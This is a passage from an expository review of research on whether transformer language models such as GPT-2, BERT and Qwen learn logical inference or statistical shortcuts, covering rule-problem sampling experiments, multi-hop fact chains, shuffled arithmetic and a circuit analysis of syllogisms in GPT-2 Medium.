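Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, which is about as large as the largest GPT-2, on syllogisms made of nonsense words. It scored 93% on syllogisms with real words, partly because the scoring accepted any answer that included a correct conclusion. Pythia contradicted itself in 74% of its answers, mostly by writing "nothing follows" alongside some other conclusion. Its accuracy also fell from 83% with two premises to 54% with four. LLaMA-3 8B, given the same training, still scored 85% with four premises and almost never contradicted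 itself, so the lenient scoring doesn't explain its accuracy.

Requiring the model to name the premises it needs makes lucky guesses less likely. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of statements and a conclusion, and asked for the smallest set of statements that proves the conclusion. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 was right 86% of the time on new lists. It scored 64% on longer proofs when trained only on short ones, and 57% on shorter proofs when trained only on long ones. The second result is more surprising, because a solver that can link ten statements should be able to link three. Adding three solved examples of the same scheme to each training item raised the 64% score to 76% and the 57% score to 71%.

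Word associations may also explain some gains from fine-tuning on syllogisms, according to *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). Training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could make "All X include Z" more likely just by linking X to Z. The same link would mislead the model if the sentences began with "some".

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these studies to controlling for word counts. Each problem offers four conclusions, each with its own proof. A program then breaks three of the proofs by deleting one premise or by adding or removing a "not". The wrong options therefore have nearly as much support in the text as the right one, although deleting the last rule of a proof can leave its conclusion unmentioned.

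Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on these problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for a correct final answer after it wrote out its steps. It learned to solve at least 90% of new problems of the kind it had trained on. With the richest set of logical rules, its average on eight outside tests of mathematics and general reasoning also rose, from 49.4% to 60.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce these gains on the outside tests. The trained models' accuracy still fell to chance on proofs about three times as long as those in training. But they could not have learned to solve the problems by completing each conclusion with a leftover predicate, as GPT-2 could have in 2020.

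## Transformers trained on rule problems and the statistics they learn

To study how models come to rely on shortcuts, researchers have trained transformers on artificial rule problems, whose statistics they can measure and change. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this with BERT in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). At the time, the near-perfect scores of the RuleTaker models were among the best evidence that a transformer could learn to reason from examples, and Zhang and colleagues asked whether such scores could be misleading.

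### A task that BERT could solve perfectly

Their problems, called SimpleLogic, give some facts about Alice and some rules, and the solver must decide whether one further statement about her follows. In one problem, Alice is lonely and the solver must decide whether she is dull. She is, because lonely people are tame, tame people are friendly and friendly people are dull, but those three rules are listed among more than sixty others. Some rules have two or three conditions, as in "If lonely and hypocritical, then perfect". A problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives and takes at most six steps. The word "not" never occurs, so a solver needs only modus ponens and, unlike in Lily's problem, never has to use a rule backwards.

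Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with *n* layers can, with the right weights, solve every SimpleLogic problem that takes at most *n* − 2 steps. They proved this by constructing the weights by hand. The weights carry out forward chaining, which starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats.

The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules. Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining, in two parts. The first part uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between places in a text. For each condition of a rule, attention finds the facts and consequents with the same adjective and copies over whether any of them counts as proved so far. The second part checks whether all the conditions of a rule hold. If the copied values are *a*, *b* and *c*, and *s* is their sum, the layer computes

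10 · [ReLU(*s* − 2.3) − ReLU(*s* − 2.4)],

where ReLU(*x*) is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. A proved condition has a value of at least 0.8, and an unproved one has a value of at most 0.2. With three proved conditions, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the rule's consequent now counts as proved. With even one unproved condition, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Rules with fewer conditions get fillers that are always true.

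Zhang and colleagues put these weights into a 12-layer BERT, and it solved every problem of up to ten steps. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them.

### Two ways of sampling the same problems

To see what training finds, they gave an ordinary BERT hundreds of thousands of problems and their answers. They generated the problems in two ways:

- Rule-priority sampling picks facts and rules at random and then works out what follows.
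- Label-priority sampling first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, and then picks random facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but some problems are much more likely under one than under the other. The right answer to a problem doesn't depend on how someone generated it, so a model that had learned forward chaining should do equally well on both samples. These are the accuracies by number of steps:

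| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Each model was nearly perfect on the kind of problem it was trained on and close to guessing on some problems of the other kind. The last row is especially hard to reconcile with forward chaining. The model did better on six-step problems than on two-step ones, even though a solver that chains forward must complete two steps before it can complete six.

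A model trained on both kinds had near-perfect scores on each. But when Zhang and colleagues changed label-priority sampling slightly, so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs, the model's accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%.

They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That seems right for the model trained on label-priority problems. The other model is harder to judge because it still answered 96.0% of unfamiliar three-step problems correctly. It may have learned to follow short chains and guess at long ones, in which case a single verdict on whether it reasons would hide that difference.

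### Why logic problems contain shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues argue that logic problems contain shortcuts no matter who writes them, whereas shortcuts in ordinary language data often come from the writers' habits. In SimpleLogic, adding a rule can make more statements provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so problems with many rules are more likely to have the answer "yes". The answer was "yes" for 49.9% of rule-priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

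Other statistics also help predict the answer. "Yes" is more likely when a problem has more facts. It is less likely when the rules have many conditions, because a rule applies only if all its conditions hold.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a clue, Zhang and colleagues built a rule-priority sample in which that number no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. The model trained on the original sample got 95.5% of that sample's six-step problems right, but only 88.3% of those in the new one. A model trained on the new sample got 68.1% of the six-step label-priority problems right, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original. So BERT had relied on the number of rules, and removing that one clue improved its performance on unfamiliar problems but left it far from solving them.

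Removing many clues at once quickly becomes impractical. Suppose that a share *p* of the problems with a certain feature have the answer "yes". To balance them, one keeps all the "no" problems and an equal number of "yes" problems, and throws the rest away. This keeps 2(1 − *p*) of them, so one has to generate

1 / [2(1 − *p*)]

times as many problems to end up with the same number. With exactly 15 facts, *p* is 0.908 and the factor is about 5.5. If the rules must also have a certain average length, the factor is 20, and fixing the number of rules as well raises it to 55.6. That is for a single combination of three features.

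György and colleagues explain why a learner may not learn the exact rule even from a sample that covers every kind of problem. For example, when comparing two numbers of fifty binary digits each, the rules "the first is greater" and "the first is at least as great" give different answers only if the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ random pairs. A learner that has seen a billion examples will almost certainly have seen none on which the two rules differ.

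### Why counting consequents pays

A similar argument applies to the heuristics suspected in GPT-2, which concern a single predicate rather than the number of rules in the whole problem. Each additional rule that ends in "guilty" is another possible way to prove that Jill is guilty.

Vompa and Tammet (2026) measured how well such counts predict the answer in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. In their rule-priority problems, the correlation between how often the queried predicate occurs and whether it is provable was 0.431. The number of rules that end in the predicate was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.486, and alone accounts for about 24% of the variation in the answers. The number of times the predicate occurs in if-parts had a correlation of only 0.259.

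In label-priority problems, the correlations were close to zero (−0.068 for all occurrences and 0.090 for consequents), probably because this method gives nearly every predicate a rule that ends in it, whether or not the predicate is true. A model that had learned from rule-priority problems to count occurrences would get almost no help from counting here, which fits the failures Zhang and colleagues saw.

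These correlations explain why a model trained on random rule problems would learn to count words. They are weaker evidence about why GPT-2 counts words, because it was trained on web pages, and the tendency of texts to repeat words could by itself have produced the same behavior.

### Training on pairs with opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet tried to make counting useless during training. For each problem, they generated a second one that was as similar as possible but had the opposite answer. Their networks read symbols, but the idea is easy to show with Jill:

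- Jill is green. If someone is green, then they are loud. If someone is empty, then they are tall. If someone is **loud**, then they are guilty.
- Jill is green. If someone is green, then they are loud. If someone is empty, then they are tall. If someone is **tall**, then they are guilty.

Jill is provably guilty only in the first version. Both versions have three rules, and exactly one ends in "guilty".

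Real rule-priority problems often contain several proofs of the same statement, so a program had to remove rules or facts one after another until no proof was left. It replaced most of the removed rules with rules that had the same consequent but unmet conditions. The edited problems therefore matched the originals only approximately, whereas a test would ideally use exactly matched pairs.

The new problems overcorrected. The correlation between occurrences and provability was −0.298 among them and 0.078 in the combined training set. For consequents, the correlation fell from 0.486 to 0.131. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network could still rely on counting if it could tell the original problems from the altered ones. It could then apply one kind of counting to the originals and the opposite kind to the altered problems.

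They also show why such pairs put pressure on a model that relies on counts. Let φ be the list of counts for a problem, and suppose that the model scores the problem by multiplying each count by a weight and adding up the results, which gives *w* · φ. To separate the two members of a pair by a margin ε, it needs

|*w*| ≥ ε / |Δφ|,

where Δφ is the difference between their counts. The more alike the counts are, the larger the weights have to be, and standard training methods penalise large weights. If the counts are identical, no weights will do.

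### When the pairs helped

The pairs helped the networks learn to reason only when combined with what Vompa and Tammet call a corrective objective. Under this objective, the network trains on two outputs for every problem, a direct answer and a chain of thought that lists the forward-chaining steps. Neither output can use the other, but the same weights have to produce both.

The networks for this comparison had eight layers and trained only on rule-priority problems of up to six steps. Adding the paired problems changed the accuracy of their direct answers as follows, in percentage points:

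| Tested on | With the corrective objective | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Label-priority, up to 6 steps | +7.1 | −0.6 |
| Label-priority, 7 to 12 steps | +9.2 | +2.2 |
| Rule-priority, up to 6 steps | −0.5 | −27.5 |

In a separate comparison, networks trained on half the original problems plus their partners, which kept the training set at its usual size, improved as much as networks trained on the full doubled set. The 7.1-point gain therefore did not come from having twice as many problems.

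The loss of 27.5 points is stronger evidence of shortcuts than the gains are. In the plainest version of the network, accuracy on new rule-priority problems of the kind it had trained on fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, though the problems were no harder than before. Once the counts stopped predicting the answers in training, the network learned little to replace them, so much of the 87.9% had probably come from counting and similar shortcuts. Some of the loss may also reflect a slower start, since the paired problems made training harder in general.

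The corrective objective itself helped more than the pairs. It raised direct accuracy on label-priority problems of up to six steps by an average of 18.9 points. Vompa and Tammet think that training the model to write out proofs stores steps in its weights that it can reuse when it answers directly.

### More layers

A transformer that answers directly must do all its computation in one pass through a fixed number of layers. With chain of thought, it can write down an intermediate result and pass through all its layers again for the next one. Direct answers should therefore be less accurate than chain of thought on long rule chains, and the gap should close as the network gets more layers.

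Vompa and Tammet trained networks of 8 to 128 layers with both the pairs and the corrective objective. All of them trained on rule-priority problems of up to six steps, and these are their scores on label-priority problems:

| Layers | Direct, up to 6 steps | Chain of thought, up to 6 steps | Direct, 7 to 12 steps | Chain of thought, 7 to 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
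| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

With 48 or more layers, direct answers scored within one percentage point of chain of thought at every number of steps in the training range. On longer chains, the gap narrowed substantially, but chain of thought scored higher even at 128 layers.

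This result is much better than BERT's in 2022. The networks had never trained on label-priority problems, and the best of them answered nearly all the shorter ones correctly without writing any steps. A transformer can evidently learn a way of answering rule problems that still works when the problems' statistics change.

But without the corrective objective, extra layers did not help, and networks of 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 65.6%, 53.9% and 61.6% on the shorter problems. The task was also simpler than reading English. Each symbol came with a label that marked it as a fact, a condition, a consequent or the query, so the networks didn't have to identify the parts of a rule from "if" and "then".

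### One method or several

A network could solve a chain by either of the two methods that solve Jill's first puzzle. Repeated modus ponens takes at least one layer per step, but merging neighbouring rules first, by the chain rule, can take fewer. From A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, one layer could produce A → C and C → E, and the next could merge these into A → E. Each round doubles the number of steps a rule spans, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps in the chain.

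Merging works well when every rule has a single condition. With several conditions per rule, the merged rules accumulate conditions, and their number can grow exponentially.

Vompa and Tammet looked for signs of both methods in an eight-layer network by reading off its provisional answer after each layer. With one condition per rule, the right answer to an n-step problem usually appeared after about log₂(n) layers, so after three layers for six steps. With three conditions per rule, it appeared only after about n layers. The network thus seems to merge rules when that is easy and otherwise to derive facts one by one.

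They present this as an interpretation, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it neatly. Forward chaining through six steps should take about six layers, yet networks that answered directly needed 48 to match chain of thought. Merging would take even fewer layers and would never prove the intermediate statements. In the larger networks, though, it became easier to read off which intermediate statements were provable. They suggest that the networks do something in between.

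Repeating a single operation seems to suit the task. In one comparison, a network that ran the same layer eight times scored 95.9% on label-priority problems of up to six steps, compared with 89.1% for a network with eight different layers.

ChainRuler's rules all have one condition, so GPT-2 could in principle have taken either route.

### Chains of remembered facts

Vompa and Tammet used a small network of a newer design. Two studies from 2025 trained networks with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, changing only how the network represents each word's position.

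Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, taught such a network facts about invented people, such as that Jennifer's instructor is Robert. They then asked it questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" This is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts. The network had to answer directly. They trained it on all the facts and some of the questions, then tested it on other questions.

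It learned to answer questions with two, three and four hops, but each additional hop took about ten times as many training questions:

| Hops | Training questions needed for over 80% accuracy | Possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 |

The network's accuracy was still 6.3% after training on a million four-hop questions, but 100% after training on two million. It can't have memorised the answers, because it had seen only an eighth of the possible four-hop questions.

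The network needed two million training questions to learn four-hop problems because the relations could be combined in so many ways. Each hop could use any of 20 relations, which makes 160,000 four-hop sequences. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough. Training the network on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones also reduced the number needed, to 100,000.

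The researchers found very clear evidence inside the network that it met the process standard. They replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from a question that had a different person at one of the hops, then measured how much less probable the right answer became. Changing the first person in the chain had an effect mostly at the first layer, changing the second had an effect at the second and third layers, and so on upwards. The network looked up one person after another, and its answer depended on each of them.

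A longer chain therefore needs more layers. Networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers were the smallest to pass 90% on two, three and four hops. Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If the pattern of attention doesn't depend on which person the question starts from, then for some sets of relations a network needs

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

layers for *k* hops, where *p* is the number of bits per number, *d* the width of the network and *H* the number of attention heads per layer. The bound grows linearly with *k*, but extremely slowly. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 32-bit numbers, the denominator is about 2.4 million, so the formula would allow a single layer for any chain of realistic length. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem that a real network needs roughly one layer per hop.

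### Arithmetic in a shuffled order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, gave a 12-layer network chains of sums such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b,

and asked for the last value. To keep the numbers small, they counted modulo 23, so that 23 becomes 0 again. When the lines always came in the order of the calculation, the network reached 100% on problems of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had trained on none that long. Tests of its internal states showed that it computed one line at a time and passed the result on to the next.

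But a fixed order makes the task easier. The variable in each line always stands for the result of the line before, so the network never has to look up which line defines "b". When Lin and colleagues shuffled the lines in training, accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%.

The errors point to a particular shortcut. In the example, one can ignore the variables and add up the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is the right answer. The order of the lines makes no difference to the sum, just as the order of the rules makes no difference to a program that counts consequents. The trick fails if the second line is b = 3 − a, because the 6 and the 2 then have to change sign. These are the accuracies on shuffled five-step problems, sorted by how many lines subtract a variable:

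| Network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 24 layers, starting from GPT-2's released weights | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| The same, with many more training problems | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |

The first row is what one would expect from adding up signed numbers. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

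Lin and colleagues conclude that the larger networks also use the shortcut, since they still fail when nearly every line subtracts a variable. The other two rows seem to show something less simple, because a program that only added up signed numbers would go wrong as soon as one line subtracted a variable, and these networks mostly did not. They must have learned to handle some changes of sign. Problems in which all four lines subtract a variable were also rare in training, about one in 256 of the five-step problems, so the networks had little chance to learn them. With more training problems, accuracy on these rose from 8% to 44%.

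### The released GPT-2

ChainRuler problems resemble the shuffled arithmetic more than the ordered kind, because their sentences come in random order. That makes them harder to learn, but GPT-2's architecture does not prevent it from solving them. If a chain takes about one layer per step, even the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, has more than enough for Jill's two rules. The version that Betz and colleagues tested has 48 layers.

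GPT-2 does have one handicap compared with BERT, because it reads from left to right and can't use a later fact while it processes a rule. The weights that Zhang and colleagues constructed for BERT would not work in GPT-2 unchanged. In Vompa and Tammet's experiments on label-priority problems of up to six steps, an eight-layer network that read from left to right scored 77.7%, and one that could look at the whole problem at once scored 85.7%. The networks of Yao and colleagues also read from left to right, but they did all their lookups at the last position before the answer, where the whole question was visible. GPT-2 could do the same.

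GPT-2's training is the more likely obstacle. The networks that learned to follow chains of rules trained on very large numbers of such problems, and the best ones also trained on written proofs and on pairs of problems in which counting words was useless. GPT-2 trained on web pages, which contain arguments, but nobody selected those arguments so that word counts would fail to predict their conclusions.

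Starting from released weights did not clearly reduce the number of examples GPT-2 needed to learn chains of facts. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest released GPT-2 on their larger set of questions, it needed as many training questions as the network trained from scratch, 200,000 for three hops and two million for four. The comparison is not exact because the two networks represented word positions differently. But if pretraining on web pages had given GPT-2 a general way of linking one fact to the next, it would probably have needed far fewer examples. In the arithmetic task, starting from released weights did help the 24-layer network, though not enough to solve the hardest problems.

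Much larger models trained mainly on ordinary text have the same difficulty. Vompa and Tammet asked several released models of about 30 billion parameters for direct answers to their problems. The models did no better than guessing on label-priority problems of two or more steps.

György and colleagues describe an experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the researchers behind SimpleLogic, that started with a transformer whose weights solved a logical task exactly. Training it further on correct examples of that task, with the usual aim of predicting the next word, could make its solution inexact.

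## What GPT-2's internal parts do with a syllogism

Most of the evidence about the released GPT-2 comes from its answers, which can't show how the model arrived at them. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined the model's internal parts while it completed this argument:

All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are ...

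The right completion is C. This is a syllogism, an argument from two premises that share a term. It works like the chain rule, with "all A are B" in place of "if someone is A, then they are B". *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, published in 2025, is a revised version of the study.

They filled in letters of the alphabet and counted an answer as right if GPT-2 gave C a higher probability than B. They used each set of three letters in all six possible orders, so a model that chose only by letter preference would score 50%. GPT-2 Medium (345M parameters) scored 67% on 90 such problems.

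### Patching, ablation and the logit lens

GPT-2 keeps a long list of numbers for each word it processes, and every layer adds to those numbers. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads. While the model processes a word, each head gives a weight to every word up to that point and copies information mainly from the words with the highest weights, which are the words it "attends to". GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all. Head 11.10 is head 10 of layer 11, with both numbered from zero.

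Activation patching tests what a head contributes. Researchers run the model on a clean problem, such as the one above, and on a corrupted one, such as "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". The corrupted premises no longer connect, so B becomes the better completion. They then rerun the corrupted problem, replacing one head's output with its output from the clean run. If the model's preference for C returns, that head carries information that matters for the answer.

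Kim and colleagues measured the preference by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and

logit(C) − logit(B) = log [p(C) / p(B)].

A difference of 0 means that B and C are equally probable, and a difference of 0.69 means that C is twice as probable. A common score for patching, which Nguyen and colleagues use, is

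share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the logit difference in that run. If it is 1 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching, the head restores 75% of the effect.

Kim and colleagues ablated, or removed, a head by replacing its output with its average over many problems, which deletes whatever is specific to the current problem. A set of heads is necessary if performance drops without it, and sufficient if performance holds up when all the other heads are removed. They call a set a circuit if it is both necessary and sufficient.

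The logit lens shows which words a part of the model makes more or less likely. GPT-2 normally converts its numbers into scores for words only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this conversion earlier, for example to the output of a single head.

### From reciting B to choosing C

The circuit in GPT-2 Medium first pushes the model towards a wrong answer, B, which would repeat the first premise. At the last "are", the text ends in "A are", and B followed those words the last time they occurred. Three early heads attend to the first B and copy it to the end of the text.

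Four induction heads respond to the repetition of B. An induction head attends to the word right after an earlier occurrence of the current word. At the second B, these heads attend to the position just after the first B, which probably already holds information about B from other heads.

Head 11.10 uses this information when the model processes C in the second premise. It attends to the second B and lowers B's score. To check this, Kim and colleagues applied the logit lens to the head's weights and got a 26-by-26 table of how attending to each letter changes the score of every letter. The diagonal was clearly negative, so the head lowers the score of whichever letter it attends to.

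Later heads, called mover heads, carry this information to the end of the text. Three of them copy C, and a fourth lowers B further. To find the movers, Kim and colleagues replaced all the letters in the problem and tested which heads, when patched, restored the preference for C or for B. Information favouring B reached the last word from about layer 10, and information favouring C from about layer 14.

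| Heads | What they do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | Attend to the first B and copy it | Favour B |
| 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Match the second B with the first | Supply information to head 11.10 |
| 11.10 | Attends to the second B and lowers its score | Favours C |
| 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Attend to C and copy it | Favour C |
| 19.1 | Attends to the second B and to A | Favours C by lowering B |
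| 17.2, 23.10 | Copy B late in the process | Favour B |

Removing these heads one by one steadily worsened performance. The average logit difference returned to its original level when only these heads remained.

### Is suppressing B an inference?

GPT-2 Medium prefers C in 67% of cases, which is hard to explain if it only counts words. B occurs twice in the premises and C once, so a program using the mention-counting heuristic would answer B every time and score 0%. The result is weaker evidence against consequent-counting, because B and C each end one premise, so a program that counts consequents would have to guess and score 50%.

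But suppressing the repeated term is also a rule about words. It is essentially the unused-predicate strategy that could explain much of what GPT-2 learned from fine-tuning on valid arguments, and here it always gives C as the answer. Kim and colleagues partly agree. They describe the circuit as a form of internal error correction and say it differs from how a human expert would apply rules of inference, although they also call it a content-independent reasoning mechanism.

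The patching experiment doesn't distinguish between these readings. Changing the second B to D breaks the argument and removes the repetition, so head 11.10 could be responding to either change. A useful control would be "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". Here B still occurs twice, but the premises don't imply that all A are C. If head 11.10 lowered B just as much, it would be responding to the repetition.

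Other studies have found many of the same heads active in tasks that involve no logic. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a book to". Some heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice, others stop the model from attending to "Tom", and others copy the remaining name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same process in GPT-2 Medium, which ranked the right name above the repeated one every time. One of the most important heads was 19.1, which attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, much as it does with B in the syllogism.

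Merullo and colleagues also studied questions about the colours of objects and sentences about a war that began in 1732 and has to end in a later year. Across these tasks, they name nine of the fourteen heads in the table above, in similar roles. Among these, heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and 11.1 help match repeated text, and 14.14 and 15.14 copy words. Head 11.10 is not among the nine, but most of the syllogism circuit evidently consists of general-purpose heads that find, copy and avoid words that have already appeared.

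GPT-2 could have learned to suppress repeated words without learning any logic. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head lowers that word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's effect and improves the model's predictions overall. Head 11.10 need not work in exactly the same way, but if a model copies too readily, training would tend to favor heads that reduce copying.

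Induction heads don't by themselves show that a model combines premises either. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes small transformers whose induction heads matched and copied. This let them learn the relations between neighbouring items in an ordering perfectly, but they could not infer the relations between items further apart.

### Fifteen forms of syllogism

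Checking whether the circuit works for other arguments is a better test of the two readings. Kim and colleagues tried all fifteen forms of syllogism that are valid whatever the terms stand for. In each one, GPT-2 Medium had to choose B or C as the last word of the conclusion.

| Premises | Conclusion | Accuracy | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 84% | Necessary and sufficient |
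| All B are A. Some B are C. | Some A are C. | 68% | Necessary and sufficient |
| All B are A. Some C are B. | Some A are C. | 68% | Necessary and sufficient |
| All A are B. All B are C. | All A are C. | 67% | Necessary and sufficient |
| All A are B. No B are C. | No A are C. | 59% | Necessary |
| Some B are A. No C are B. | Some A are not C. | 53% | Necessary |
| Some B are A. No B are C. | Some A are not C. | 53% | Necessary |
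| Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 43% | Necessary and sufficient |
| Some A are not B. All C are B. | Some A are not C. | 24% | Neither |
| No B are A. All C are B. | No A are C. | 24% | Neither |
| All B are A. Some B are not C. | Some A are not C. | 22% | Necessary |
| Some A are B. No B are C. | Some A are not C. | 18% | Necessary |
| Some A are B. No C are B. | Some A are not C. | 9% | Neither |
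| All A are B. No C are B. | No A are C. | 8% | Neither |
| No A are B. All C are B. | No A are C. | 4% | Neither |

Kim and colleagues point out that the circuit is necessary and sufficient in all four forms where accuracy is above 60%. They take this as evidence that GPT-2 has a mechanism that can transfer from one form to another.

However, in every one of these forms, B occurs twice in the premises and C once. A program that applied the rules of logic would score 100% on all of them, as would one that always avoided the repeated term. A program that counted mentions and chose the more frequent term would score 0%. GPT-2's scores range from 4% to 84%, so it matches none of these programs.

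The wording of the premises explains much of the variation. "Some A are B" and "Some B are A" mean the same thing, and so do "No A are B" and "No B are A". The table therefore contains several problems twice, with the same logical content but a different word order. These are the pairs that differ only in the first premise:

| First premise | Second premise | Accuracy with A before B | Accuracy with B before A |
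|---|---|---|---|
| Some A are B / Some B are A | All B are C | 43% | 84% |
| Some A are B / Some B are A | No B are C | 18% | 53% |
| Some A are B / Some B are A | No C are B | 9% | 53% |
| No A are B / No B are A | All C are B | 4% | 24% |

Accuracy was higher every time B came before A in the first premise. The early heads that repeat the first premise may explain this. The problem ends with "A are", so if the premise is "Some A are B", the heads can repeat the B that followed those words earlier, but if it is "Some B are A", they have nothing to repeat. A solver that understood the premises would treat both versions alike, so GPT-2 Medium fails a robustness standard here.

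Reversing the second premise from "No B are C" to "No C are B" had a different effect. It lowered accuracy from 59% to 8% when the first premise was "All A are B" and from 18% to 9% when it was "Some A are B", but accuracy stayed at 53% when it was "Some B are A". Accuracy was worst when both premises ended in B, averaging 11% across those forms, compared with 47% where one premise did and 57% where neither did.

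This resembles the pattern in ChainRuler, since the last term of "All A are B" corresponds to the consequent of a rule. But counting consequents doesn't explain all of it. In "All B are A. Some C are B", the premises end in A and B, and GPT-2 still preferred C in 68% of cases.

Forms with "no" or "not" also score lower. The ten with one of these words average 27%, compared with 66% for the five without. All four forms in which both premises end in B contain a negation, which may partly explain their low scores. It can't fully explain them, because the other six forms with a negation average 38%, compared with 11% for these four.

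Kim and colleagues also replaced the letters with numbers, and "All ... are" with phrases like "Each ... is". The circuit remained necessary and sufficient, so it doesn't depend on particular symbols or on the word "all". But B was still the repeated term in these tests, so a program that avoids repetition would also pass them.

A test that separates the readings needs problems in which the right answer is the more frequent one. For example:

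All A are B. All B are C. All D are C. All E are C. Therefore, all A are ...

C is still right, but it now occurs three times and B twice. A program that avoids the more frequent of the two letters would answer B. A program that picks the more frequent letter would answer C here but B in the original problem. Only a program that follows the premises would get both right.

### Real words, other sizes and fine-tuning

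To test whether the circuit ignores meaning, Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with ordinary words. Some problems had true premises, such as that all men are humans and all humans are mortal, while others had false ones, such as that all people are blond.

Removing the circuit made GPT-2 perform worse whether the premises were true or false. When Kim and colleagues kept only the circuit, GPT-2 recovered much of its performance on problems with true premises but did not recover fully on those with false premises. Other heads must therefore contribute when the words have meanings, and the researchers suggest that these heads encode knowledge about the world.

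Further evidence comes from changing only A, the subject of the argument, for example from men to pilots. This should not affect the choice between B and C. With letters, the logit difference changed by an average of 0.00, but with real words it fell by an average of 0.66, which roughly halves the odds of C against B. The effect varied a lot between problems (±1.27 with words and ±0.64 with letters). The subject may therefore still have mattered in individual letter problems, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

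The circuit also depends on the size of the model. GPT-2 Small, with 117M parameters, mostly failed at the task. Kim and colleagues report that performance with letters rose by 140% from the small model to the medium one. This implies that the small model's accuracy was about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, as if it usually recited the first premise. Kim and colleagues nevertheless found a similar suppression pattern in all four sizes by patching.

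Larger models did not always do better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was also tested on ChainRuler, did worse with letters and better with real words. Kim and colleagues suggest that world knowledge has more influence in larger models. They also found the pattern in two Pythia models. The one with 410 million parameters scored 99% with letters and the one with a billion scored 30%, so a model can evidently have the suppression mechanism and still usually choose B.

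Kim and colleagues also examined a copy of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on the argument corpus of Betz and colleagues. Its activation patterns were almost identical to those of the released model, and they conclude that the circuit comes from the original training on web pages. If so, the fine-tuned models may succeed partly because GPT-2 already tended to avoid a term that had occurred twice. But fine-tuning could have changed other things without much effect on the patching results.

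### Why the circuit would not solve ChainRuler

GPT-2 Medium's preference for C does not necessarily contradict the largest GPT-2's preference for frequent words in ChainRuler, because the tasks differ in ways that matter for this circuit. The syllogism has one step, two candidate answers and no distractors. The wrong candidate is always the repeated term, so lowering that term's score is enough to find the right answer.

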